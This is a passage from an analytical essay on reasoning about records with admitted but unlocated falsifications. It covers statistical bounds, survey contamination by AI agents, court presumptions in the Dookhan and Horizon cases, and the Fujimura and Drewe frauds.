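2. Nobody knows *b*, but it must lie between 0 and 1.
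3. If every insertion has the feature, *b* is 1 and *a* is (*Q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). If none has it, *b* is 0 and *a* is *Q*/(1 − *p*). The true share among genuine entries lies between these two figures.
4. The reader may care about the whole population, including the cases that the false entries replaced. Those cases make up a further share *p*, and anything from none to all of them might have had the feature. The range then runs from *Q* − *p* to *Q* + *p*.

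Since a share cannot be negative or exceed 1, the reader cuts off each range at 0 and 1.

Suppose that 60% of the entries in a complaints file concern late deliveries and that at most 5% of the file is synthetic. Among the genuine complaints, the share about late deliveries is between 55/95 and 60/95, or 57.9% and 63.2%. If the synthetic entries overwrote real complaints, late deliveries made up between 55% and 65% of all the complaints customers made. In either case the share is more than half, and the company can act on that without identifying the synthetic entries.

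The narrower range also holds for the whole population if an entry's chance of being replaced does not depend on what it would have shown. Horowitz and Manski call such data "contaminated", and call data "corrupted" when they cannot make that assumption.

The method stops being useful on one side at the breakdown point, the contamination share at which one of the limits reaches 0 or 1. For a share, the breakdown point is the smaller of *Q* and 1 − *Q*. In the complaints file it is 0.40, because if 40% of the entries could be synthetic, all the genuine ones might be about late deliveries. The lower limit would still be one third. It reaches zero only when 60% of the entries could be synthetic, and at that point the file gives no information about the true share.

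Horowitz and Manski tried the method on real data that closely resembled records with admitted, unlocated edits. In its 1989 income survey, the US Census Bureau filled in estimates where households had not responded or had given incomplete answers, then published tables that mixed the estimates with real answers. In the working-paper version, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), Horowitz and Manski put the share of affected households at no more than 12.1%. The tables gave 51.5% of households an income below $30,000. The bounds on that share were 44.8% and 58.6% for households that had answered in full, and 39.4% and 63.6% for all households. These ranges are wide even though the Bureau is among the world's most careful statistical agencies and inserted its estimates in good faith.

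### Finding a credible ceiling

These ranges are only as reliable as the ceiling on *p*, and even the 12.1% in the Census example is doubtful. The Bureau reported that it could not interview 4.5% of households and that 8% of people in the remaining households gave incomplete answers. Horowitz and Manski inferred that at most 8% of the interviewed households had incomplete answers. But if every household had two people and no household had more than one incomplete answer, 8% of the people would affect 16% of the households. The ceiling would then be nearly 20%, and the range for households that answered in full would widen to roughly 40% to 64%.

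Horowitz and Manski insist that researchers need a ceiling on the share of bad data. Reporting a single figure doesn't remove that need, because without a ceiling researchers cannot know how far wrong the figure is, or even that the error has a limit. Statisticians who build methods to withstand bad data have sometimes suggested that gross errors usually make up 1% to 10% of routine data. That range gives some idea of how often clerks mistype entries, but not of how many entries a person chose to plant.

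Recent work still takes the ceiling from outside the data. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) treats it as a known or identified constant. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) uses the bounds to choose between two medical treatments when some trial results are unusable, and assumes the contamination rates come from experts or from checks on earlier trials. With a rate of 5% in each group, the range for the difference between the treatments is ten percentage points wide. In that example, the person choosing can see which results are unusable, which nobody can do with an unlocated edit.

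Few keepers of altered records can offer a history of checks. An admission of three insertions usually shows only that there are at least three, but a reader who wants to discount in proportion needs a maximum. If the hypothetical record of 1,000 entries held 30 random insertions instead of three, the chance that a 20-entry summary includes at least one would rise from 5.9% to about 46%. For *Roadrunner*, the maximum of three lines rests on Neville's word, with some support from Tenaglia.

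Online surveys show how much difference the ceiling can make. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed tests for AI agents, depending on which of seven platforms they used, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. Suppose a survey reports 60% agreement without identifying who failed. If 6% of its respondents were agents, agreement among the humans was between 57% and 64%. If 41% were agents, it was between 32% and 100%.

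The failure rate only approximates the share of respondents who are agents, since some humans fail and some agents may pass. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly failed 2.4% of the humans, about 39.5% of respondents on the worst platform were agents, just under the breakdown point for a survey reporting 60%. If the tests missed even a few agents, the share was above the breakdown point.

A ceiling can also go out of date. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) notes that earlier estimates found few agents on most platforms, but argues that those estimates are a poor guide to the future because agents now cost less and take less skill to set up. A finished film doesn't have this problem, since the number of synthetic lines in it won't grow.

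### Insertions aimed at the entries that matter

A low ceiling on the share of synthetic entries gives a reader little assurance if somebody chose where to put them. In the random example, the reader's 20 entries had a 5.9% chance of including at least one of the three insertions. If a forger knew which 20 entries the reader would use and put all three insertions among them, that chance would be 100%. Each of the 20 would then have a 15% chance of being synthetic, although the share for the whole record would still be 0.3%.

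Even a suspicion that the forger targeted the reader's 20 entries changes her figures. Suppose she puts the chance of that at one in ten and otherwise assumes random placement. The risk to her summary rises to about 15%, and the risk to each entry rises to nearly 1.8%, about six times the figure for random placement alone. Most of her doubt now comes from her guess about the forger rather than from the admitted number of edits.

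Most survey agents are not meant to push the results in a particular direction. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, explain that the people who run them want to earn a few dollars for taking a survey about, say, shampoo, and have no stake in the result. The agents' answers are still worthless, because the agents have never used shampoo.

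People have more reason to tamper with an election poll. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*, Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 synthetic respondents would have been enough to change the leader in polls from the last week of the 2024 American campaign. So few can be enough when the race is close and they all back the same candidate. If one candidate leads a hypothetical poll of 1,000 people by 510 to 490, adding 21 synthetic respondents who all back the other candidate would put that candidate ahead by one, although only about 2% of the enlarged poll would be synthetic. If the 21 answered at random, the original leader would probably stay in front.

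Horowitz and Manski's bounds work well against this kind of targeting, because they allow for every insertion favoring the same answer. A reader who knew that up to 21 respondents were synthetic would calculate that the new leader had between 49% and 51% of the genuine answers, and rightly conclude that she could not tell who was ahead.

The bounds can be wrong when a reader selects part of a record and applies the ceiling for the whole record to it. Suppose a file of 1,000 entries contains up to 50 insertions, a ceiling of 5%, and only 100 entries bear on the reader's question. All 50 insertions could be among those 100. If 60% of the 100 have a given feature, the share of genuine entries with that feature could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, whereas applying the 5% ceiling would give a range of 57.9% to 63.2%. She can use the 5% ceiling for her selection only if she has reason to think that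 insertions were no more likely there than elsewhere.

*Roadrunner* fails this condition almost by definition, because Neville had lines synthesised only where there was no recording. A researcher needs the film as evidence that Bourdain said a line only if she cannot find the line elsewhere, such as in an old broadcast or audiobook, and she cannot find any of the synthetic lines elsewhere.

The average for the narration is therefore wrong for almost any line she might want to quote. In the earlier example, two of the 100 lines were synthetic, so the average was 2%. Suppose that only ten of the 100 lines appear in Bourdain's writing and have no known tape. If both synthetic lines are among those ten, as Neville's account of how he made them suggests, each of the ten has a 20% chance of being synthetic, and none of the other 90 is synthetic.

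Netflix's *The Andy Warhol Diaries* also used an AI voice, to read from Warhol's diaries, but announced it early in the first episode. UnHerd's *Welcome to Fake Barn Country* (2023) suggests that this may be why the response was relatively positive. Because of the announcement, viewers could also treat the diary readings as Warhol's words in an artificial voice, and they had no reason to doubt the interviews.

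Defenders of proportional discounting can correctly reply that the 20% is itself a proportional discount, and that the reader's only mistake was to average over too many lines. In the best version of their view, the reader sorts the lines by how likely someone was to fake them, then discounts each group separately. But nobody can work out from Neville's admitted total how to sort the lines or how many synthetic ones belong in each group. Neville could quickly tell the researcher, but without his help she has to rely on guesses about his reasons and any tapes she can find.

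## The case for making the record-keeper bear the doubt

A third response to admitted edits is to count the doubt against the person or institution that made or kept the record if outsiders cannot find out whether an entry is genuine. In the case of *Roadrunner*, Neville knows which lines are synthetic and researchers have to guess, so anyone could treat an untraced line of narration as synthetic until he produced the original recording.

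If the record-keeper bears the doubt, nobody needs to estimate how much of the record is false or guess at a forger's motives. Courts have developed this approach most fully for government laboratories, whose results help send people to prison. In these cases people rather than machines corrupted the records, but the judges had the same problem as the film's viewers, because they knew that some entries were false and could not tell which.

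### Annie Dookhan's certificates

Annie Dookhan was a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. Police sent the laboratory suspected drugs, and two chemists signed a certificate stating what each sample contained, which prosecutors used as evidence. In 2012 she admitted to "dry labbing" for two or three years. She had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few, and reported results for all of them as if she had tested each one. At least a few times, she had also contaminated a negative sample to make it positive. Her main motive seems to have been to look productive. Investigators estimated that she had worked on samples in more than 40,000 cases.

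She told them that she might not be able to say which samples she had tested properly. This is worse than *Roadrunner*, where at least one person has the list. The same problem would arise if a program inserted entries into a file and nobody logged them.

A dry-labbed certificate could still name the right drug. A sample that looked like several confirmed samples of cocaine probably was cocaine, and its certificate was false only in implying that a chemist had tested it. Nobody knows how many certificates were false only in that way, or how many named a drug that wasn't there.

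Rakim Scott's case shows how this affected a defendant. Boston police arrested him in April 2011 on an outstanding warrant and caught him trying to hide five bags of what looked like crack cocaine. The laboratory tested the contents on 10 June, and Dookhan's signature was on the certificate. Eleven days later, supervisors took her off laboratory work for removing samples from the evidence locker without permission. In September, before any of this was public, Scott made an admission that Massachusetts courts treat as a guilty plea. He later asked to withdraw it.

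In *Commonwealth v. Rakim D. Scott* (2014), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court used a test from a federal appeals court. Under that test, a defendant who wants to withdraw a guilty plea because of government misconduct must show that a government agent committed egregious misconduct in his case before he entered the plea, and that it affected his decision to plead guilty.

Scott could not prove that Dookhan had done anything wrong in his own case. The court had previously turned away defendants who could point only to a police officer's crimes in other people's cases. But Dookhan was the only witness to most of her misconduct, and she had not targeted particular defendants whom she might remember. The judges thought that even truthful testimony from her was unlikely to settle what had happened to a given sample. They therefore adopted a conclusive presumption, which no evidence can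 rebut, that egregious government misconduct had occurred in any defendant's case where Dookhan had signed the certificate as an analyst.

Scott still had to show a reasonable probability that he would have gone to trial if he had known about Dookhan. A judge could consider the other evidence against him, how generous the plea deal was, and consequences such as deportation. The court left this burden with defendants because they could be expected to have evidence of why they had pleaded guilty. Scott had filed no statement of his reasons, so the court set aside an order in his favour and sent the case back. I think the soundest part of the decision is that each side bore the doubt about the matters it was better placed to explain.

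### Where the presumption stopped

Daniel Francis had gone to trial instead of pleading guilty, and in 2006 a jury convicted him of trafficking in at least 28 grams of cocaine. Police had found two bags of drugs in a false-bottomed can in his car. Dookhan's certificates listed their weights as 19.66 and 19.04 grams, so the charge depended on both. The trial judge refused him a new trial, partly because no evidence showed that Dookhan was breaking the rules as early as 2006. She had confessed to dry labbing only as far back as about 2008.

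In *Commonwealth vs. Daniel Francis* (2016), the court reversed that decision. It applied the presumption to trials as well as pleas and set no starting date, because the full extent of the misconduct might never come to light. The court treated the use of the certificates at trial as an error, then asked whether it could have influenced the jury. Francis had told police that he sold a quarter to half a kilogram of cocaine every week and a half, but the court did not find the remaining evidence about the identity and weight of the drugs overwhelming, and it ordered a new trial.

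The judges did not find that anyone had fabricated the certificates. They explained that such a finding would have made using the certificates a constitutional error, and they applied the test for lesser errors instead. Francis therefore benefited from a presumption of misconduct in his case, but the judges did not decide whether his certificates were accurate.

Five days later the court refused to extend the presumption further. Admilson Resende had pleaded guilty to selling cocaine, and for three of the seven samples in his case Dookhan had only loaded sealed vials into a testing machine and started it. One colleague had prepared the vials and another had interpreted the results. *Commonwealth vs. Admilson Resende* (2016) gives several reasons for treating these samples differently. The machine ran at a fixed speed, so tampering with it would not have made her look more productive. A chemist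 who had worked with her testified that he did not see how anyone could influence its results undetected. The state's inspector general had also found no evidence that she tampered with samples assigned to other chemists.

The court in effect narrowed the suspect results to those Dookhan had both the opportunity and a reason to falsify. She had signed the certificate for a fourth sample, so Resende got the presumption for that one, but it didn't help him because the judges did not believe that news of her misconduct would have changed his plea. A detective had bought drugs from him five times, field tests on earlier purchases had indicated cocaine, and his sentence was much lighter than he might have received after a trial.

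### More than 20,000 defendants

By May 2016, prosecutors had listed more than 20,000 people with convictions in cases where Dookhan had tested the drugs. They sent almost 21,000 letters that September. By late October, defendants had filed 20 motions, which the prosecutors took as a sign that most people did not want to reopen old cases. The judges blamed the letters. The envelopes carried the name of a claims company in Philadelphia, and the letters left out the right to a free lawyer. An interpreter said the Spanish version had mistranslated "criminal clerk's office" as the office of a clerk who was a violent felon.

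Public defenders asked the court to throw out all the convictions. It declined in *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), because doing so would have presumed that the misconduct had made a difference to every defendant, which *Scott* had left each of them to prove. The judges also regarded permanent dismissal as a last resort, and thought that new trials could still be fair. They ordered a procedure in three stages instead:

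1. Prosecutors had 90 days to go through their lists and permanently drop every case that they would not or could not retry. For each case they kept, they had to certify that they had enough evidence without Dookhan's work, such as a new test, a positive field test or an admission the defendant had made before she signed.
2. The remaining defendants would receive a proper notice, at the prosecutors' expense.
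3. Defendants who could not afford a lawyer would get one. If the public defenders could not find enough lawyers, a judge could vacate the convictions of those left without one.

The evidence required at the first stage is meant to be independent, but a new test of the stored sample may not be fully independent. If Dookhan had contaminated that sample, a second chemist would find the drug she had added. A field test done before the sample reached the laboratory avoids this problem but is less precise.

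Justice Hines, dissenting, wanted to dismiss every case. She doubted that prosecutors would voluntarily give up thousands of convictions or finish the review in 90 days. In April 2017 they dropped more than 21,000 cases. By one estimate, about 62% of the convictions were for possession alone, and nearly all the defendants had served their sentences. Few of these cases were worth keeping once prosecutors had to find independent evidence and pay for the notices. The result was close to the mass dismissal the court had refused to order, but the prosecutors, who wanted to rely on the record, had chosen which parts of it to defend.

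### Breath tests and missing worksheets

The court applied the same presumption in *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023), for about 27,000 people whose drunk-driving cases involved one model of breathalyser. A state police office calibrated the devices and kept the records. In 2017 a judge found the devices' results from June 2011 to September 2014 presumptively unreliable because the office had no written calibration procedure. Prosecutors could still use a result if they proved that the particular device had been in good order.

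It then emerged that the office had defied an order to hand over all its calibration worksheets. It had produced 1,976, of which 11 recorded failures, and deliberately withheld another 432, all recording failures. The failure rate was about 0.6% in the sheets it produced, but about 18% (443 of 2,408) with the withheld sheets included. A failed calibration did not mean that police then used a faulty device, since the office could try again or send the device for repair, but defendants needed these sheets to challenge the results.

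The record was incomplete, but nobody had invented a breath reading. The court nevertheless presumed egregious misconduct in every case with a test between 1 June 2011 and 18 April 2019, and excluded the readings from any later trial. This exclusion went further than *Scott*, which did not apply its presumption at retrials. But the judges again refused to dismiss all the cases, because prosecutors can prove drunk driving with other evidence, such as an officer's observations or a roadside sobriety test.

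The closing date came from an earlier order that allowed the office to earn back the courts' trust. To do so, the office had to apply for national accreditation with a good prospect of success, publish rules for disclosing evidence, and train its staff to follow them. A record-keeper that can regain trust this way has a reason to open its files.

### The British Post Office and the opposite presumption

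English courts put the burden on the people disputing the records in the Post Office cases, with disastrous results. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of these branches, and the Post Office demanded that they make up any shortfall Horizon showed. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

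A group of sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the older version of the system, some of the inserted transactions would have looked as if the sub-postmaster had entered them. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible. People made these insertions without AI, but a sub-postmaster looking at the accounts had no reliable way to identify them.

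Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Unlike the presumption in *Scott*, this one can be challenged. In practice, sub-postmasters needed error logs and technical data to raise a serious doubt, but could not get them because Fujitsu and the Post Office held them.

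In 2024 Parliament did what the Massachusetts court would not and passed an Act that quashed most of the Horizon convictions together, without checking whether each person was innocent. The Act left out people whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) puts their number at about 100 and reports complaints in July 2026 about how slowly the department was reviewing their cases.

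The presumption remained in force after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it, but no replacement had come into force by the end of that year.

### Reviewing the files one by one in Colorado

Colorado chose to examine individual cases after discovering misconduct by Yvonne "Missy" Woods, a DNA analyst at the state's Bureau of Investigation for decades. In September 2023 an intern noticed that information was missing from a case Woods had handled in 2018. The review that followed covered more than 1,000 cases. According to ABC News' *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (2026), Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to perjury, forgery, cybercrime and attempting to influence a public servant. Associated Press' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data*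 (2026) reports that a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison on 8 September.

The allegations mostly concern results that she omitted or deleted, although investigators also accused her of altering data to conceal tampering. According to an affidavit, she told them she changed data to finish cases faster. Unlike an insertion, a deletion may leave only genuine results in the file, but the file can still mislead, for example if the analyst removed a sign that a test had gone wrong. Deletions can also be easier to locate than synthetic entries, which may leave no gap if they are well made. A reviewer who knows a test's steps can look for the missing one, as the intern's discovery suggests.

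The review has given individual defendants information about their own files, which a presumption could not do. It has also been slow and expensive. State officials have said the response could cost more than $11 million, and challenges to convictions were still going through the courts when Woods pleaded guilty. One man, Michael Clark, left prison in 2025 after a court overturned his murder conviction, and prosecutors want to try him again.

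Under an older rule, the adverse inference, courts may assume that evidence someone destroyed or withheld would have hurt that person's case. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones had been of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. A conclusive presumption would not have allowed that exception. The inference is also easier to apply to a deletion than to an insertion, because it concerns what a missing item would have shown, and an unlocated insertion removes nothing but makes every item doubtful.

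### Who gains and who pays

Putting the doubt on the keeper will help some guilty people. Many of the samples Dookhan never tested probably contained drugs, and their owners benefited along with anyone she had wrongly incriminated. ABC News reported that defendants in at least two Colorado homicide cases received lighter sentences through plea deals because prosecutors feared Woods's involvement would lead to acquittals.

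A presumption of misconduct is not an acquittal, however. Resende had the presumption for one sample and his convictions stood, and Francis won only a new trial. The Massachusetts court did bar prosecutors from bringing a more serious charge or obtaining a heavier sentence at a retrial. Without that limit, an innocent person who had already served a short sentence might have been afraid to ask for a new trial.

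The alternative also harms people. Suppose a laboratory has issued 1,000 certificates, of which 50 are false, and nobody can tell which (these figures are invented). Courts that accept them all will use false evidence against 50 people, while disregarding them all will deprive prosecutors of 950 sound certificates. Moving the loss from defendants to prosecutors doesn't change the number of false certificates or help anyone find them. The court's ruling would give a historian reading Scott's file no reason to conclude that his five bags contained something other than cocaine. To judge what they contained, she would have to weigh the police evidence and the chance that Dookhan had skipped or spoiled the test, just as a reader does under a proportional discount.

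In Massachusetts, the presumption reduced the work of reopening cases, because thousands of defendants no longer had to prove the same misconduct separately. Judges still held 589 hearings in about six weeks in 2012, and a task force went through some 3.5 million laboratory documents to identify the people affected. Most of that work would have been necessary under any approach that took the problem seriously, so the workload is a weaker objection to the presumption than it may seem.

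Prosecutors also argued for finality, saying that many defendants considered the matter closed. The court accepted that some people would want to be left alone, which was one of its reasons for not reopening every case automatically. It was sceptical about the rest of the argument, because a drug conviction can lead to deportation or the loss of a job or home long after the sentence ends. Finality therefore benefits prosecutors more than people who still fail background checks because of their convictions.

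The hardest objection is that the court's rule probably covered thousands of sound results. The inspector general recommended treating samples as suspect if Dookhan had been the primary chemist, who did the initial tests. The court also included samples for which she had been the confirmatory chemist, partly because the certificates did not clearly show which role she had played. It included certificates from years before the period she had confessed to as well. The rule was easy to use because a defendant needed only her signature, whereas a narrower rule would have required evidence that defendants did not have. If a narrower rule is impossible because the keeper's records are poor, it is fair for the keeper to bear the consequences of a broad one.

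The keeper in these cases was part of the same government that wanted to use the record, so excluding an entry hurt the right party, even if the prosecutors themselves had done nothing wrong. Neville, by contrast, loses nothing when a biographer leaves out a doubtful line. The doubt would hurt him only if someone he needed, such as a distributor or broadcaster, refused to take his next documentary without a list of its synthetic lines.

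## Does one admitted edit mean there are more?

Every calculation about *Roadrunner* so far has assumed three synthetic lines, because Neville, who made them, gave that number. People who admit to altering a record often have reasons to give a low number. Two frauds that came to light around the turn of the century show how wrong such a number can be, and how hard it can be to get one at all. In both, people tampered with the record by hand, but that matters little here, since the question is whether to believe the person who did it.

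### Fujimura's confessions

The amateur archaeologist Shinichi Fujimura became famous in Japan for finding stone tools in extremely old layers of soil. His discoveries pushed the earliest known human occupation of the country back to about 600,000 years ago and earned him a reputation for having "God's hand". Ikawa-Smith (2016), in *Introduction to "Starting Over"*, recounts that some people grew uneasy about his uncanny ability, and that the Mainichi newspaper group sent a team to follow him. The team filmed him burying tools at a site called Kamitakamori. The tools were genuine, but he had falsified their age by putting them in much older layers, much as *Roadrunner* used Bourdain's real words but faked his reading of them.

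When the story broke in November 2000, Fujimura confessed to planting tools at Kamitakamori and at one other site, in Hokkaido. Powell reports in *Hoax Update* (2002) that Fujimura insisted there were no more. By October 2001 he had admitted to 42. According to The Japan Times' *Archaeologist faked finds at 42 sites* (2001), he told investigators he had "fabricated everything" at three of them.

Fujimura's second confession, to 42 sites, still left out most of the forgeries. Archaeologists examined about 3,000 artefacts from some 200 sites where he had dug or might have dug. Yajima, Ono and colleagues (2003), in *Investigation on Evaluation Methods for the Significance of the Early and Middle Paleolithic Sites*, concluded that 168 sites were forgeries. Harunari (2003), in *Fakes and Misjudgements in Japanese Archaeology*, gives a figure of about 180, and Hudson (2005), in *For the people,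 by the people*, says more than 180. Ikawa-Smith gives a lower figure of over 100, but she counts assemblages (groups of tools found together) that archaeologists have since ruled out. If 168 is right, Fujimura admitted to about 1% of the forged sites in his first confession and a quarter in his second.

The Japanese government removed Zazaragi, the site that had made his name, from its list of national historic sites. Geologists had warned in 1984 that one of the layers there seemed to come from a volcanic flow, which made the reported tools hard to explain. His finds had been most of the evidence for more than half a million years of prehistory, and publishers took the early finds out of textbooks. The archaeologist Charles Keally told Powell that the 42 sites made up virtually the whole Japanese record before the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, and that the oldest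 remaining evidence of people was 35,000 years old. *Dual Nature in the Creation of Disciplinary Identity* (Nakazawa, 2010) puts the earliest confirmed occupation at between 40,000 and 30,000 years ago.

### Drewe's false papers

Fujimura gave investigators a number, but John Drewe, a British con man, never has. In 1986 he answered an advertisement by John Myatt, an art teacher who painted "genuine fakes" in household paint, and he then sold Myatt's pictures as works by Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern masters. The pictures were not very good, so Drewe put most of his effort into their provenance. He pasted together bills of sale from photocopied letterheads and planted forged material in the archives that dealers used to check a painting's history. He had also donated £20,000 to the Tate's library and archive. Houghton, who ran them, points out in *Art libraries as a source of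 false provenance* (2003) that librarians watch for people removing things from a collection but seldom for people adding them.

A judge sentenced him to six years in prison in February 1999. Bailey (1999), in *The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century*, reported that he was thought to have sold 200 forgeries, of which police had traced 60. That October, The Art Newspaper's *The Modernist fakes mountain* (1999) said detectives feared at least 110 more were still in circulation. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) put the number recovered at only around 70.

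But these are counts of paintings, and a historian using the archives needs a count of false papers. Houghton lists a photograph of a forged Giacometti in an album from the Hanover Gallery, at least two forged exhibition catalogues in the Tate's library, and at least one in the National Art Library at the V&A. Drewe also tampered with records at the Institute of Contemporary Arts. The located insertions are few compared with the roughly 200 paintings, each of which needed a history.

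Myatt's nearly 200 fakes do not imply nearly 200 more forged records in the archives, because Drewe often needed only a photocopy that appeared to come from an archive, and one forged catalogue could support several pictures. The Tate's archivist became suspicious when she could not find the supposed originals of such photocopies. The V&A discovered that it owned a genuine copy of a catalogue Drewe had replaced with a forgery. The genuine copy lists one Giacometti and has no illustrations, while the forgery lists three and illustrates one. But Houghton could not explain how anyone had got a photograph into a bound album in a supervised room with at most five readers, and she thought some material might have been altered before the libraries acquired it. Myatt's confession did little to resolve these questions, because he had painted the pictures and Drewe had forged the papers.

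Even some of the paintings police traced are in dispute. At the trial, prosecutors displayed a *Crucifixion* attributed to Graham Sutherland as one of nine key fakes. Christie's later said an independent expert had confirmed it as Sutherland's work.

### Where to look for the rest

A person who alters a record usually has one purpose, a favourite method and limited access, so the edits tend to cluster. The Art Newspaper's list of suspect works includes five Sutherland *Crucifixions* in consecutive lots at a Christie's sale in March 1993, and five more in consecutive lots that November. Anyone who had bought another Sutherland at either sale had good reason to worry, unlike someone who had bought a Turner.

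Fujimura's forgeries were concentrated at sites he had worked on and in one period. Ikawa-Smith counts more than 14,500 Palaeolithic sites in Japan that Fujimura did not taint, so the forged ones were only about 1% of the total, but they made up almost all of the record from before the Upper Palaeolithic. It would have been wrong to apply the 1% to Kamitakamori, or to throw out a 20,000-year-old camp near Tokyo that Fujimura had never visited. Region was a less reliable guide to which sites were forged. He worked mainly around the northern city of Sendai, but other excavators invited him to advise them elsewhere, and one of the two sites in his first confession was in Hokkaido.

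Other cases of human tampering fit the same pattern. Both of Adnan Hajj's doctored photographs reached Reuters by the same route, and the Colorado DNA scandal centred on one analyst. If Neville undercounted the synthetic lines in *Roadrunner*, the extra ones are probably also among the written lines with no known tape. If there are ten such lines, as in the earlier invented example, and four are synthetic instead of two, the chance that any one of them is synthetic rises from 20% to 40%, while the other 90 lines are unaffected.

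Clustering can also lead people to suspect too much. Ikawa-Smith describes a profession split between archaeologists who won't accept any Japanese site older than 40,000 years and those who are looking for such sites again. She mentions about 100 sites that may be that old, but Satō (2016), in *Recent Research on the Early and Middle Palaeolithic in Japan*, counts about 30 from before the Upper Palaeolithic. Nakazawa says continuing criticism has made many archaeologists wary of claiming early finds.

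Some of this caution is reasonable even at sites Fujimura never visited. A doubtful flake from a 60,000-year-old layer was easier to accept when dozens of other sites seemed to show that people had been in Japan by then. Without those sites, the flake needs stronger evidence, even if there is no reason to suspect its finder. But this doesn't justify accusing other archaeologists of fraud. In 2001 Mitsuo Kagawa killed himself after a magazine accused him of faking finds at a cave in Oita Prefecture, and his family sued the magazine.

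### The admissions that nobody hears about

Fujimura and Drewe are famous because their frauds were so large, which makes them a biased sample. An admission that turns out to be small and complete is rarely news. Harunari describes one from 1961, which concerned an honest mistake. Archaeologists had accepted two iron objects from the island of Kyushu as ancient harvesting knives until Dairoku Harada realised they were broken parts of modern ploughs. He asked Teijiro Mori, the leading expert who had published the first of them, to withdraw both, and they did so in a joint paper. Nobody used the objects as evidence again.

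The same bias affects retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published article. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) observe in *The Career Effects of Scandal* that retractions for mere error hardly ever lead to editorials or press coverage, and that a few fraud cases get most of the attention.

Press coverage can greatly exaggerate how often admissions are incomplete. In an invented example, 1,000 people admit to altering a record, and 950 of them tell the whole truth. The press covers 2% of those 950, or 19 cases, but 80% of the 50 people who hid further edits, or 40 cases. Someone who knew only the press reports would think that 68% of admissions were incomplete, when the true figure was 5%. Fujimura's case proves that an admitted number can be far too low, but we can't infer from it how often that happens.

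I think how an admission comes about is a better guide than the famous cases. Fujimura confessed because he had been caught on film, and he had every reason to admit to only two of his 168 forged sites. Neville brought up the AI voice in an interview without being asked. A director hiding dozens of synthetic lines would have been less likely to mention it, so his openness is some evidence that his total of three is right. A list of the lines would be much better evidence, because other people could compare it with the tapes.

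### How far trust falls after a retraction

How many more edits there are is a separate question from how much trust people withdraw. The best measurements of lost trust come from science, where researchers can count how often others cite a scientist's earlier papers before and after a retraction. Those earlier papers were not retracted, so any loss of citations suggests that doubt has spread to them.

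*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared earlier papers by authors who had a retraction with closely matched papers by other authors. After a single retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year. The loss affected papers up to a decade old and papers up to four steps from the retracted one in the author's own citation network. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

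Azoulay and colleagues ran a stricter test. They took 376 American medical academics who had an article retracted and compared their earlier work with that of 759 others who had published in the same journals. They excluded earlier papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one, because citations to those might fall just because the topic had lost credibility. Citations to the remaining papers fell by 10.7%, and the loss appeared to be permanent. The drop was 17.6% when the retraction was for misconduct and 8.2% when it was for a mistake.

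The 8.2% is compatible with the finding that self-reporting removes the penalty, because a mistake is still a mistake when somebody else discovers it. Readers may credit the confession itself. They may also sensibly assume that a person who reports one error would have reported any others.

Doubt can also fall on the wrong person. In the sample of 376, it was clear for only 24 academics whether they were to blame, so readers usually knew that a team's paper was bad without knowing whose fault it was. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) found that eminent co-authors lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent ones lost many, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. Earlier research cited by Azoulay and colleagues found that even related papers by scientists with no part in the retracted paper lost between 5% and 10% of their citations.

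### How far trust ought to fall

Readers can't tell from citation counts whether these penalties are fair. A 10% loss is too harsh if all of a scientist's earlier papers are sound, and much too lenient if a third of them are fabricated. In the model Azoulay and colleagues use, the right penalty depends on how confident readers already were in the scientist and on a likelihood ratio, α, which is how many times as likely an unreliable scientist is to have a retraction as a reliable one. A retraction divides the odds that a scientist is reliable by α. If readers were 80% confident that a scientist was reliable (odds of 4 to 1) and α is 4, their confidence should fall to 50%. If α is only 1.5, it should fall to about 73%. In this model, the severity of the offence matters only through its effect on α.

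By this standard, the scientific community may overreact to fraud. Its response makes sense if misconduct reveals more about a scientist than a mistake does. If so, and if eminent scientists are more reliable on average, misconduct should account for a smaller share of their retractions. Azoulay and colleagues found that eminent scientists had fewer retractions overall, but about the same ratio of misconduct to mistakes as everyone else. Readers may overestimate what fraud reveals, or they may hear more about fraud than about mistakes. They may also be withholding citations as a punishment, like Lees with Neville's other films. The test assumes that eminent scientists are more reliable, which past scandals might give readers reason to question.

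The same model applies to an admission. Here the ratio compares how often people with further hidden edits make that kind of admission with how often people without them do. It is probably high for a confession forced by a film crew, but it may be below 1 for an unprompted one, in which case the confession is a reason to think that there are no edits beyond those admitted.

### Genuine entries that someone calls fake

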